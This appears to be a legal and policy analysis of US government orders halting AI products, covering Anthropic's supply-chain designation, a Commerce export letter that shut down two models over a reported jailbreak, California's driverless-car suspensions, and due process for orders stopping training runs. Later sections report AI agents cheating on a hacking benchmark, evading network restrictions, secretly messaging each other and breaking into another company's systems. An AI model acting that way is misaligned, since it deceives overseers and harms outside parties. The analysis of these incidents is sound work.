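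Section 4713 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks in the procurement*, normally requires an agency head to get a joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer, then notify the supplier and let it respond. The agency head can "temporarily delay" the notice after determining that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, but must give the supplier notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable after the agency has dealt with that interest.

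Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. On 8 April three judges refused, but agreed to hear the case quickly. In their order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they called the meaning of "urgent" in section 4713 a novel and difficult question, which they did not need to answer to deny the stay. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict.

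Anthropic also asked the Pentagon to reconsider the designation. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reported that the Pentagon upheld it in early June, about three months after the original notice. Anthropic complained that the government had been slow to tell it even about this decision.

In its final decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), issued on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit rejected all of Anthropic's challenges. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, set out the statute's urgency exception and concluded that the department had the authority to exclude Anthropic, even though the company heard the reasons only afterwards. The majority also held that Anthropic had received constitutional due process, because the department quickly told it about the exclusion and the reasons for it,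 then gave it a fair chance to object.

Both of those steps followed the decision, so the majority accepted a later hearing. The notice came quickly, five days after Hegseth's post and one day after the formal determination. The fairness of the later hearing is more debatable. Hegseth had already told the public that the decision was final, and his own department will reconsider it. Three months is also about as long as the 90 days in *Mallen*, but in that case a grand jury had reviewed the evidence first.

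The majority saw a much stronger case for the exclusion than Lin did. It relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, and noted that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas. The Pentagon was therefore unsure whether Claude would work when needed. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), a lawyer for Anthropic had answered at the May argument that the government could simply not buy a product that did not meet its needs, instead of attaching a damaging label to the company.

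Judge Henderson, who had written *Ralls*, dissented. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reported that she concluded section 4713 did not authorize the action, and so did not reach the First Amendment claim. She disagreed with the majority about the reach of the statute, so her dissent is not authority for a right to earlier notice.

### Do the two rulings conflict?

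Both courts can be right because the statutes differ. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Section 4713 covers the same risk from "any person", including someone who would "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. An American company that openly insists on limits fits the second definition more easily than the first. Lin's ruling that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk under one statute did not oblige the D.C. Circuit to reach the same result under the other.

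The government's actions also differed in scope. Lin reviewed a ban across the federal government and an attempt to cut the company off from every business that works with the military. The D.C. Circuit reviewed the Pentagon's decision about its own supply chain, including contractors' use of Claude in their work for the department. *Mathews* generally requires less procedure when the loss is smaller, and the statute in the D.C. Circuit case expressly allowed late notice in urgent cases.

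A statutory urgency exception can explain only part of the disagreement about due process, because Congress cannot authorize less procedure than the Constitution requires. Both cases arose from the same contract dispute and the same week of announcements, and in both Anthropic learned the government's reasons after the decision. Lin held that the Constitution required the Pentagon to hear Anthropic first, while the D.C. Circuit held that prompt notice afterwards was enough.

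The courts conflict most directly on the First Amendment. Lin relied on Hegseth's attack on the company's "arrogance" and on the memorandum, which said that the risk had increased when Anthropic began engaging "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Katsas looked instead at the timing, as Reason reported. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and the Pentagon had still given it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January. The Pentagon acted only when the company refused the contract term. This chronology is good evidence that the refusal set off the dispute, but it is weaker as an explanation of why the Pentagon then went beyond declining to renew a contract.

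Neither court has to follow the other, because appeals from Judge Lin's rulings go to the Ninth Circuit and a California district judge cannot bind the D.C. Circuit. Miller (2026), in *Anthropic touts district court win in appellate blacklisting fight*, reported that Anthropic had urged the D.C. Circuit to give Lin's ruling some weight and that the government had opposed this. Both judgments can also be in force at once. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under section 4713, but it cannot use Hegseth's post to forbid a defence contractor from using Claude for unrelated work.

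The September ruling is harder to reconcile with *Hesai*, which a different panel of the same court had decided 38 days earlier. Under *Hesai*, the hearing must come first unless the government makes a particularized showing that earlier notice would cause harm. Anthropic already knew the Pentagon was about to act, and reading a four-page memorandum in advance would not have enabled it to block the exclusion. One panel of the D.C. Circuit cannot overrule another, so later courts will have to read the two decisions together.

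The government's best argument for distinguishing *Hesai* is that section 4713 requires a formal finding of urgency and gives the company a chance to respond afterwards, while the statute in *Hesai* did neither. The government could add that it was engaged in a military operation and worried about a product already inside its systems, whereas the decision to put a company on an annual list could wait. Both points have some force. But if a general reference to military operations is enough, the requirement of a particularized need would rarely restrain the Pentagon.

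A win on notice alone might not have helped Anthropic much in the D.C. Circuit. Under the remedy in *Hesai*, the court would probably have left the exclusion in place while the Pentagon heard the company, and the Pentagon had already reconsidered and refused. Anthropic's statutory argument was more useful because a court that agreed with Henderson would not have to wait for a later hearing.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading of the statute, and argued that Congress's own statements about the law pointed to different threats. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would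 probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive branch. Granting a rehearing would ordinarily vacate the September judgment, which is the government's best recent authority for giving notice after the fact.

Until then, an official who wanted to stop a training run on national security grounds could cite the September ruling to justify acting before giving notice, if a statute allowed it and the official gave reasons within days. It would be safer to satisfy *Hesai* as well by recording, before issuing the order, how that particular developer could use a day's warning to defeat the order's purpose.

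## What happened when US officials stopped AI products at once?

The nearest real equivalent of the Friday call came on Friday, 12 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two most advanced AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Late that evening, it switched both off for all its customers. California officials have acted almost as abruptly against driverless cars, taking Cruise's off the road in October 2023 and barring Waymo's from freeways in November 2026. All three orders restricted the use of a finished product, and none told a company to stop training an AI system.

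### A licence requirement that worked as a stop order

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that a named export now needs a licence. It sends these letters fairly regularly and does not publish them. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, they typically concern sales of chips or chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China.

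The letter to Anthropic was far broader. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times carries its report in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" Anthropic had to apply for a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even if nothing crosses a border. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

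Anthropic could in theory have kept the models running by getting a licence or shutting out foreigners, but neither was realistic that evening. The requirement applied at once, and the company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time. A licence was also unlikely, because under the regulation Lutnick cited, as published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export control office, officials review applications with "a presumption of denial". So Anthropic turned the models off for Americans too. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, also lost access.

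Anthropic's other models remained available, and the company could still train new ones, although its foreign researchers could not use Fable or Mythos in their work. The law firm Mayer Brown warned in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that, on a broad reading of the letter, companies might need licences for foreign staff who develop or maintain AI systems. That requirement would come closer to interfering with training.

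### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Lutnick cited export control laws but did not say what the danger was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), posted the same day, Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around the safeguards that stop it from helping with tasks such as hacking. The officials had given the company only verbal evidence.

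Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In a demonstration that the company reviewed, the model found a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic wrote that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It added that the US government, the UK institute and private testers had helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, it said, though it conceded that someone probably would eventually. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, no leading developer could release a new one.

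Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global (2026) reported. He would not confirm or deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". When a lawmaker asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. According to public reports summarized by Mayer Brown, the jailbreak gave access to the model's full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. If so, a delay of even a few days could have given other people time to learn the technique.

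A short exchange could have narrowed this dispute. Officials could have run the same code through GPT-5.5 and compared the results, perhaps that afternoon. This would have tested Anthropic's main factual claim before hundreds of millions of people lost access, though it would not have shown what else the technique might unlock, which may have been the government's real worry.

Kessler confirmed that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and said that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licences, so Commerce has to consult more widely about a single application than it did about the letter, which required licences for the whole world.

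### Did export control law reach this far?

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. The first was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, including by informing a single company that it needs a licence. But the text, which LegalFix reproduces, covers technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and the identification process must include a period for public comment. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. Kessler's answer about interagency review described how BIS issues letters but did not address how it identifies a technology.

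The second ground was a regulation, 15 CFR 744.22(b), which lets BIS tell a company that specific exports need a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that they will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern some factual basis. But it called the letter's worldwide scope unprecedented, since the regulation names particular countries and the letter covered every foreigner. That included people with no obvious link to those services, such as a Canadian programmer, though the government could reply that a user in any country could share a password with them.

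Commerce also had to treat use of a model over the internet as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of software is not an export if the user does not receive the technology or its source code. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that at least some lawmakers thought BIS lacked it.

### What can a court still review?

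A company would normally raise these arguments under the APA, but export controls are largely exempt from it. Section 4821(a), in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, exempts the functions officials exercise under the export control statute from sections 551, 553 through 559 and 701 through 706 of the APA. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure*, in a copy updated in March 2026, has the same wording. The only two exceptions concern penalty proceedings.

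The exemption removes most of the protections a company would use against an ordinary summary stop order. Section 558 no longer guarantees a warning before an agency suspends a licence. A court cannot postpone the order under section 705 or set it aside as arbitrary under section 706. *Loper Bright* probably does not help the company much, because the Supreme Court based that decision on section 706.

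One remaining option is to claim that the agency acted ultra vires, or beyond its powers. The D.C. Circuit's *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022) shows how hard such a claim is to win. FedEx had paid $370,000 and then $500,000 to settle charges that it had helped customers export goods without the required licences. It then challenged Commerce's view that a carrier can be liable for a violation it did not know about. The court ruled against FedEx, holding that an ordinary legal mistake was not enough. FedEx had to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers and broken a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. The court repeated an earlier description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

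Eleven days later the same court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled against a Chinese textile company in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022). Commerce had accused the company of using forced labour at its spinning mill in Xinjiang and put it on the Entity List, whose members generally cannot receive American exports. The company argued that the statute's instructions for the list refer to threats such as weapons and terrorism but not human rights. Judge Katsas, who later wrote the September ruling against Anthropic, relied on a catch-all clause that lets the Secretary take any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit. He gave no weight to the company's argument about a bill that would have added human rights abuses to the list's purposes. He also doubted that an ultra vires claim could be used to enforce an agency's own regulations.

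*Changji* would have made it difficult to challenge Commerce's letter to Anthropic. A court might not enforce the link to particular countries because it appears in a regulation, and the pending bill on remote access would not prove much. The public comment requirement is a better argument because Congress put it in the statute, but Commerce could still cite the regulation as a separate ground for the letter or rely on the catch-all clause.

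The exemption applies only to the APA and does not free Commerce from the Constitution. FedEx also argued that liability without knowledge violated due process, and the district court rejected that claim on its merits without treating section 4821(a) as a bar. FedEx did not appeal that ruling. Changji made a due process claim in its lawsuit but did not rely on it when seeking an injunction. Neither case decided whether Commerce must give notice and reasons before it restricts an American company's product, but a company should be able to bring that claim.

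Anthropic could reasonably have argued under *Ralls* that it was entitled to see the unclassified evidence before the order took effect. *Hesai*, decided two months after the letter, also requires a specific justification for acting before notice. The risk of a jailbreak spreading could be such a justification, but it does not explain why Commerce withheld its reasons once both models were off.

### Eighteen days

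Anthropic could also have appealed within the Commerce Department. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, a company has 45 days to send a written appeal to the under secretary, who can refuse a hearing and must decide within "a reasonable time". The order stays in force unless he suspends it, and his decision is final. The under secretary in June 2026 was Kessler. Anthropic would have been asking him to overrule a letter signed by his boss, so he would have been far from the neutral decision-maker that *Goldberg* required.

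Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Its technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, three days after the letter. The lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers. Some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada who could not do their jobs without the models. Legion sued in Washington on 23 June and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as The Next Web reported. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded the export control statute, a separate emergency powers law and the APA. Section 4821(a) would have been an immediate obstacle to the APA claim.

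On 26 June, Lutnick let certain organizations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. His letter credited "significant progress" in the talks, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained restricted, and Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* noted that Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the requirements again.

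Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a letter dated 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he attributed the change to a BIS evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Legion then dropped its suit, so no judge ruled on the first letter. One of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the case was about whether an agency could cut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

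The talks probably restored access faster than a court would have, and a government that believed it faced an urgent risk could fairly count that as a success. But Anthropic was bargaining while its best products were switched off. In his 26 June letter, Lutnick wrote that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not elaborate. Anthropic might have agreed to less if it had seen the evidence or could have gone quickly to a judge.

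This is also why critics thought the power was open to abuse. Just Security noted speculation that the administration had singled Anthropic out, given that the Pentagon had earlier designated the company a supply chain risk. Commerce could have addressed the suspicion by publishing its concerns and the steps needed to resolve them. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Kessler did not think that more regulation would mean more security. An executive order from early June had asked developers to voluntarily share new models with the government before release. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow that path, which makes the arrangement only partly voluntary.

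Anthropic wrote in its 12 June statement that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the letter did not meet this standard.

### Driverless cars in California

Companies already need a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to operate driverless cars in the state, and state regulations let the department suspend a permit immediately when public safety requires it.

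The DMV used this power against Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It found that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown officials the whole video.

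Cruise thus knew the case against it and could demand a hearing after the suspension. The timing weakened the DMV's claim of an emergency, because the department had received the full video on 13 October and then let the cars carry passengers for another eleven days. Judge Greene might have doubted the emergency, while Judge Walton, who accepted a longer delay in *Cardinal Health*, would probably have allowed the department time to study the evidence. The suspension had no end date. Cruise could continue development by testing its cars with a safety driver, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

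Three years after the Cruise order, the DMV acted more narrowly against Waymo. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction area on Highway 101. Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The DMV cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", which had continued despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident had involved no injuries or collision.

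The California DMV changed Waymo's permits rather than suspending them. It added a freeway restriction to the deployment permit on 11 November, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the restriction also covered the permit for driverless testing. The DMV announced the restriction publicly six days after adding it. The restriction lasts until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, so the department largely controls when it ends.

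| | Anthropic | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of order | 12 June 2026 | 24 October 2023 | 11 November 2026 |
| Instrument | "Is informed" letter | Suspension of two permits | Freeway restriction on two permits |
| Reasons given | Laws cited, danger not explained | Unsafe cars and misrepresented information | Repeated entry into construction zones |
| Main evidence | A disputed jailbreak | A crash and video of it | Incidents on two highways |
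| Duration | 18 days | No end date | Until Waymo fixes the problems |
| What could continue | Other models and all training | Testing with a safety driver | Driving on other roads |

Waymo said it was working with the DMV to resume freeway service. If those talks failed, Waymo would have a strong constitutional claim to a prompt hearing. *Barchi* required one for a suspended racing licence, and under *Doehr* even a partial restriction on property can trigger due process protection. The DMV would still have a good defence for acting before a hearing, because it had seen the same failure more than once and earlier measures had not stopped it.

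The DMV could also keep its order narrow because Waymo controls which roads its cars use. Lutnick's restriction applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic could not separate them from its other customers, so the restriction became a shutdown for everyone.

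## How would a court weigh an order to stop a training run?

No US official is known to have ordered a company to stop a training run, so a judge reviewing the Friday call would have to reason from cases about banks, mines and pharmacies. The judge would first ask whether the developer had lost anything that due process protects. If it had, the judge would use the *Mathews* test to decide whether the developer should have had a hearing before the order took effect. The developer might also argue that training is a form of speech, and if the judge agreed, the government would have to follow a stricter procedure.

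### Does the developer lose a protected interest?

The developer's simplest claim is that the order deprives it of the use of its computers. It would still have the computers, but a partial and temporary loss was enough for due process protection in *Doehr*, and a company that cannot use its computers for the job it bought them to do has lost more than Doehr did. Many developers lease their computers, but that probably makes no difference, because the customers in *Fuentes* did not yet own their stoves and stereos outright and the Supreme Court still protected their right to keep using them.

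The developer could also rely on its freedom to carry on a lawful business, but this claim is weaker. DJI lost its due process case because it could not show that the government had largely shut it out of its business, and a developer that has to stop one run can still sell its existing models. The Constitution also does not protect a right to innovate. As Mark and Scher explain, Congress needs only a rational reason for an ordinary economic regulation. It could therefore forbid large training runs altogether without hearing from each company, though due process matters when an official applies such a law to one developer.

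Mark and Scher doubt that courts would find a protected interest in developing a model that does not exist yet, although they think money already spent might create one. They rely on *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), in which a Wisconsin state university declined to renew a teacher's one-year contract and gave no reason. The Supreme Court held that a property interest requires "a legitimate claim of entitlement", not merely a hope, and David Roth's contract promised him nothing after the first year. But a developer in the middle of a run already has computers, code and a partly trained model, which it can protect as a trade secret, so its claim does not depend on a model it only hopes to build.

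If Congress required a licence for large runs, the licence would be property. *Bell v. Burson* (1971) concerned a Georgia law that suspended an uninsured driver's licence after an accident unless the driver put up money to cover possible damages. The Supreme Court held that the state first had to decide whether there was a reasonable possibility that the driver was liable. Mark and Scher infer that an AI company might be entitled to a hearing on its own fault before losing a licence. They also note that in *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979) the Court let a state suspend drivers' licences without a prior hearing for refusing an alcohol test. A police officer can see a refusal, whereas fault in a collision is often disputed. An AI regulator would likewise have an easier case against a developer that had refused to run a required test than against one it accused of building a dangerous model.

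Mark and Scher recommend that the statute specify exactly when the entitlement begins, and that licences lapse unless the holder renews them in time. The APA's rule on timely renewals would limit how much the government gained from these lapses.

A court might simply assume a loss of property, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Spiegel*.

### What does a stopped run cost?

The first *Mathews* factor is what the developer loses while it waits for a hearing. Most of the loss comes from hardware that ages even when idle. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that a typical US data centre with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year, including construction, hardware and energy. That is about $23.3 million a day. The annual estimate ranges from $7 billion if the hardware lasts seven years to $13 billion if it lasts three.

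A developer that leases its computers still has to pay rent while a training run is stopped. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, SpaceX's prospectus records an agreement to supply capacity at two data-centre clusters for $1.25 billion a month, or about $41.1 million a day.

| Basis for the estimate | 1 day | 3 days | 14 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt, $8.5 billion a year | $23.3 million | $70 million | $326 million | $2.10 billion |
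| Same site, hardware lasts 7 years | $19.2 million | $58 million | $268 million | $1.73 billion |
| Same site, hardware lasts 3 years | $35.6 million | $107 million | $499 million | $3.21 billion |
| Lease at $1.25 billion a month | $41.1 million | $123 million | $575 million | $3.70 billion |

Switching the machines off saves little. By Epoch AI's figures for electricity use and price, a 1-gigawatt site uses about $1.6 million of power a day, or 7% of its total cost. Depreciation is a much larger cost. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the hardware for each gigawatt of server power at $30 billion. If that hardware lasts five years, it loses about $16.4 million in value a day ($30 billion ÷ 1,825 days).

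These sums assume that the run fills the whole site and that the computers sit idle during the halt. Halting a run that used a quarter of the site would cost a quarter as much, and a developer could reduce the loss further by using the idle chips to serve customers, if the order allowed it. As a rough check, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) covers the first half of 2026, when Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure averaged about $49 million a day, including the cost of running its models for customers. A cost of $23 million a day for one run is therefore plausible but probably high for that period.

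A judge would compare the loss with the size of the company. Anthropic's revenue in the same six months was $16.3 billion, or $32.6 billion a year at that rate. On the $8.5 billion estimate, a 3-day halt would cost 0.2% of a year's revenue, a 14-day halt 1% and a 90-day halt 6.4%. The 1% benchmark in *Cardinal Health* was for irreparable harm, not for *Mathews*, but it suggests that a large developer would have trouble showing that a weekend's lost computing was a substantial loss.

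The largest developers can also survive such losses. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, although it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. A start-up that had borrowed money to rent chips for a single run might not survive a two-week stop. Powell judged the private interest in *Mathews* by the typical case, so the government would have a stronger argument if its orders mostly applied to the largest developers.

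Delay also gives competitors time to catch up, and this loss is harder to estimate. Developers' recent voluntary pauses in training give some idea of how much delay they can tolerate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one stage of training for its latest models. The company's largest planned run of that kind was still on hold when it published the post in August. It wrote that stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

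In November, Amodei (2026) announced a longer delay, in which Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

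Anthropic's choice shows that a developer can bear a six-week delay, but not how much harm a forced delay would do. The company delayed a run that it had not started, picked the dates itself and could plan other work for its staff and computers. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would use the time for later stages of their training. If so, the delay might have done it very little harm. An official's order would arrive in the middle of a run, with no warning and perhaps no end date.

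Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate concerns technical progress, not Anthropic's market share, and assumes that other research continues. This limits its value to a government lawyer who might cite it as evidence that pauses do little harm to a developer.

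### Why is a pause easier to undo than deletion?

Training produces weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Because hardware often fails during a long run, developers regularly save the weights, and whatever else they need to resume training, in files called checkpoints. After a halt, the developer can resume from the last checkpoint. If it saves one every hour, a sudden stop at the 1-gigawatt site destroys at most about $1 million of computing work ($23.3 million a day ÷ 24). Deleting every checkpoint after 90 days of training would destroy $2.1 billion of work.

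Companies' voluntary pauses suggest that interrupted training can resume without much trouble. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks and then restarted most of them. OpenAI took a step between pausing and deleting when it quarantined the weights of a model that had broken out of its test environment, which keeps people from using the model but can be reversed.

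Whether an order can be reversed affects when the hearing must come. An order to delete a model should almost always wait for a hearing, because a deleted model cannot be recreated afterward and an official can lock the files away in the meantime. A pause is less drastic because the run can be restarted, but the developer never gets the lost weeks back. If a rival releases a better model during a 90-day halt, the paused model's checkpoint may be worth much less even though it still loads perfectly.

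### How likely is a mistake?

The second *Mathews* factor is the risk that the official is wrong and the likelihood that a hearing would prevent the mistake. An official would probably base the order on an evaluation, such as a test of whether the model can break into a computer. These tests are useful but not very reliable. After its security incidents in 2026, Anthropic wrote that finding a model's most concerning behaviours before release "remains challenging" and called the field "unsettled science".

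OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows how hard a score can be to interpret. The company had tested models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises in which the model has to find a hidden answer. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of them. Most of the agents in the incident, which were copies of the models working on separate tasks, got the right answer by cheating, and OpenAI's scoring program did not check whether they had used the intended method. A regulator who saw only the score might have thought the models had mastered exercises they had cheated on. But some of the agents had also broken into real computers while trying to cheat, so the models were dangerous in a way the score did not measure.

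Evaluators and monitors can miss danger too. An OpenAI team noticed in late May that an agent was leaving messages for others and getting onto the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realize how serious this was. A developer that has not understood a problem cannot correct a regulator about it.

Testing an unfinished model adds another difficulty, because an evaluation halfway through a run measures what the model can do that day, while the official may be worried about what it will be able to do in a month. The official then has to forecast the model's abilities, and the developer may not be able to forecast them any better.

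The developer could still correct many simpler mistakes. It could tell the official that:

- the test result came from a different model;
- the model had found the answers online;
- the training computers had no connection to the internet;
- the run had already finished.

Judge Lin found a correctable misunderstanding of this kind in the Pentagon's case against Anthropic.

The value of asking the developer first depends on how often the answer would change the decision. If a one-day exchange prevented one mistaken 14-day halt in every five orders, it would save developers an average of $65 million per order ($326 million ÷ 5). A judge would have to weigh that against the danger of letting the run continue for another day, which is much harder to quantify. A one-hour telephone call would catch fewer mistakes but leave much less time for anything to go wrong.

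A hearing is less likely to settle whether a known risk is acceptable. Lifland thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the present state of risk assessment. OpenAI faced such a call in August, when it had only preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. It applied its strictest safeguards without waiting to be sure. A regulator could defend a similar decision as reasonable caution, but the weaker its evidence, the sooner it should hear the developer's side.

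### Which dangers arise before release?

The government's interest, the third *Mathews* factor, is strongest when the danger comes from the training itself. Some developers accept that such dangers exist. Amodei wrote, in the passage that Lifland quotes, that the government should be able to block internal training if it poses an unacceptable risk to the public, under "a well-defined administrative process". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Neither document has legal force, but a developer whose leaders had signed the letter would find it awkward to argue in court that training is harmless.

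| Danger | When it can arise | Would stopping the run help? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Once the developer has saved weights worth stealing | A little, because a thief would get a less capable model |
| Loss of control | When the model can act on other computers | Yes, if it is acting as part of the run |
| Dangerous internal use | Once staff put a saved version to work | Only if the order also covers saved versions |
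| Misuse by the public | After release | Yes, but a ban on release would be enough |

Theft of model weights is a serious concern, and Amodei gave protecting them as one of the two main reasons for Anthropic's delay. But a thief can copy a checkpoint just as easily after a run has stopped. An order to disconnect the storage or restrict access to it would address the danger more directly. A judge who shared Judge McFadden's concern in *Adya* about overbroad orders would want to know why the regulator had stopped the run instead.

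A model can be dangerous in internal use even if the company never sells it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an internal model that appeared more capable than Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful at the time. In the risk report that discussed this model, the company also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", and it saw signs that its models were getting faster at automating research. An order that stopped only training would leave staff free to use such a model.

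The government's best argument is loss of control. In May 2026, OpenAI models in training began to get around network restrictions. During later evaluations, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, before OpenAI stopped them in July. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible. OpenAI had to stop the evaluations as well, so an order covering only "training" might not have ended the intrusion.

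A court should also be more sceptical of an emergency order against pretraining than of one against reinforcement learning, unless the official can point to a danger such as theft. In pretraining, a model mostly learns to predict data and does not act on other computers. In reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error and may run code or use other tools, so it could cause harm immediately. OpenAI's two-week pause and Anthropic's earlier one both applied to reinforcement learning.

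### Could the order always wait for a hearing?

A developer's best argument is that a model cannot harm the public until someone releases it, so the government can let the run continue, hold a hearing and forbid the release if necessary. A large run often lasts for weeks or months, which leaves plenty of time to exchange evidence. The developer could cite *Hodel* on the need for imminent harm, and *Good* because a gigawatt data centre, like a house, is hard to hide.

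This argument is persuasive if the official fears only what customers might do with the finished model. Even if the release were due on Monday, the official could postpone it and let the training continue.

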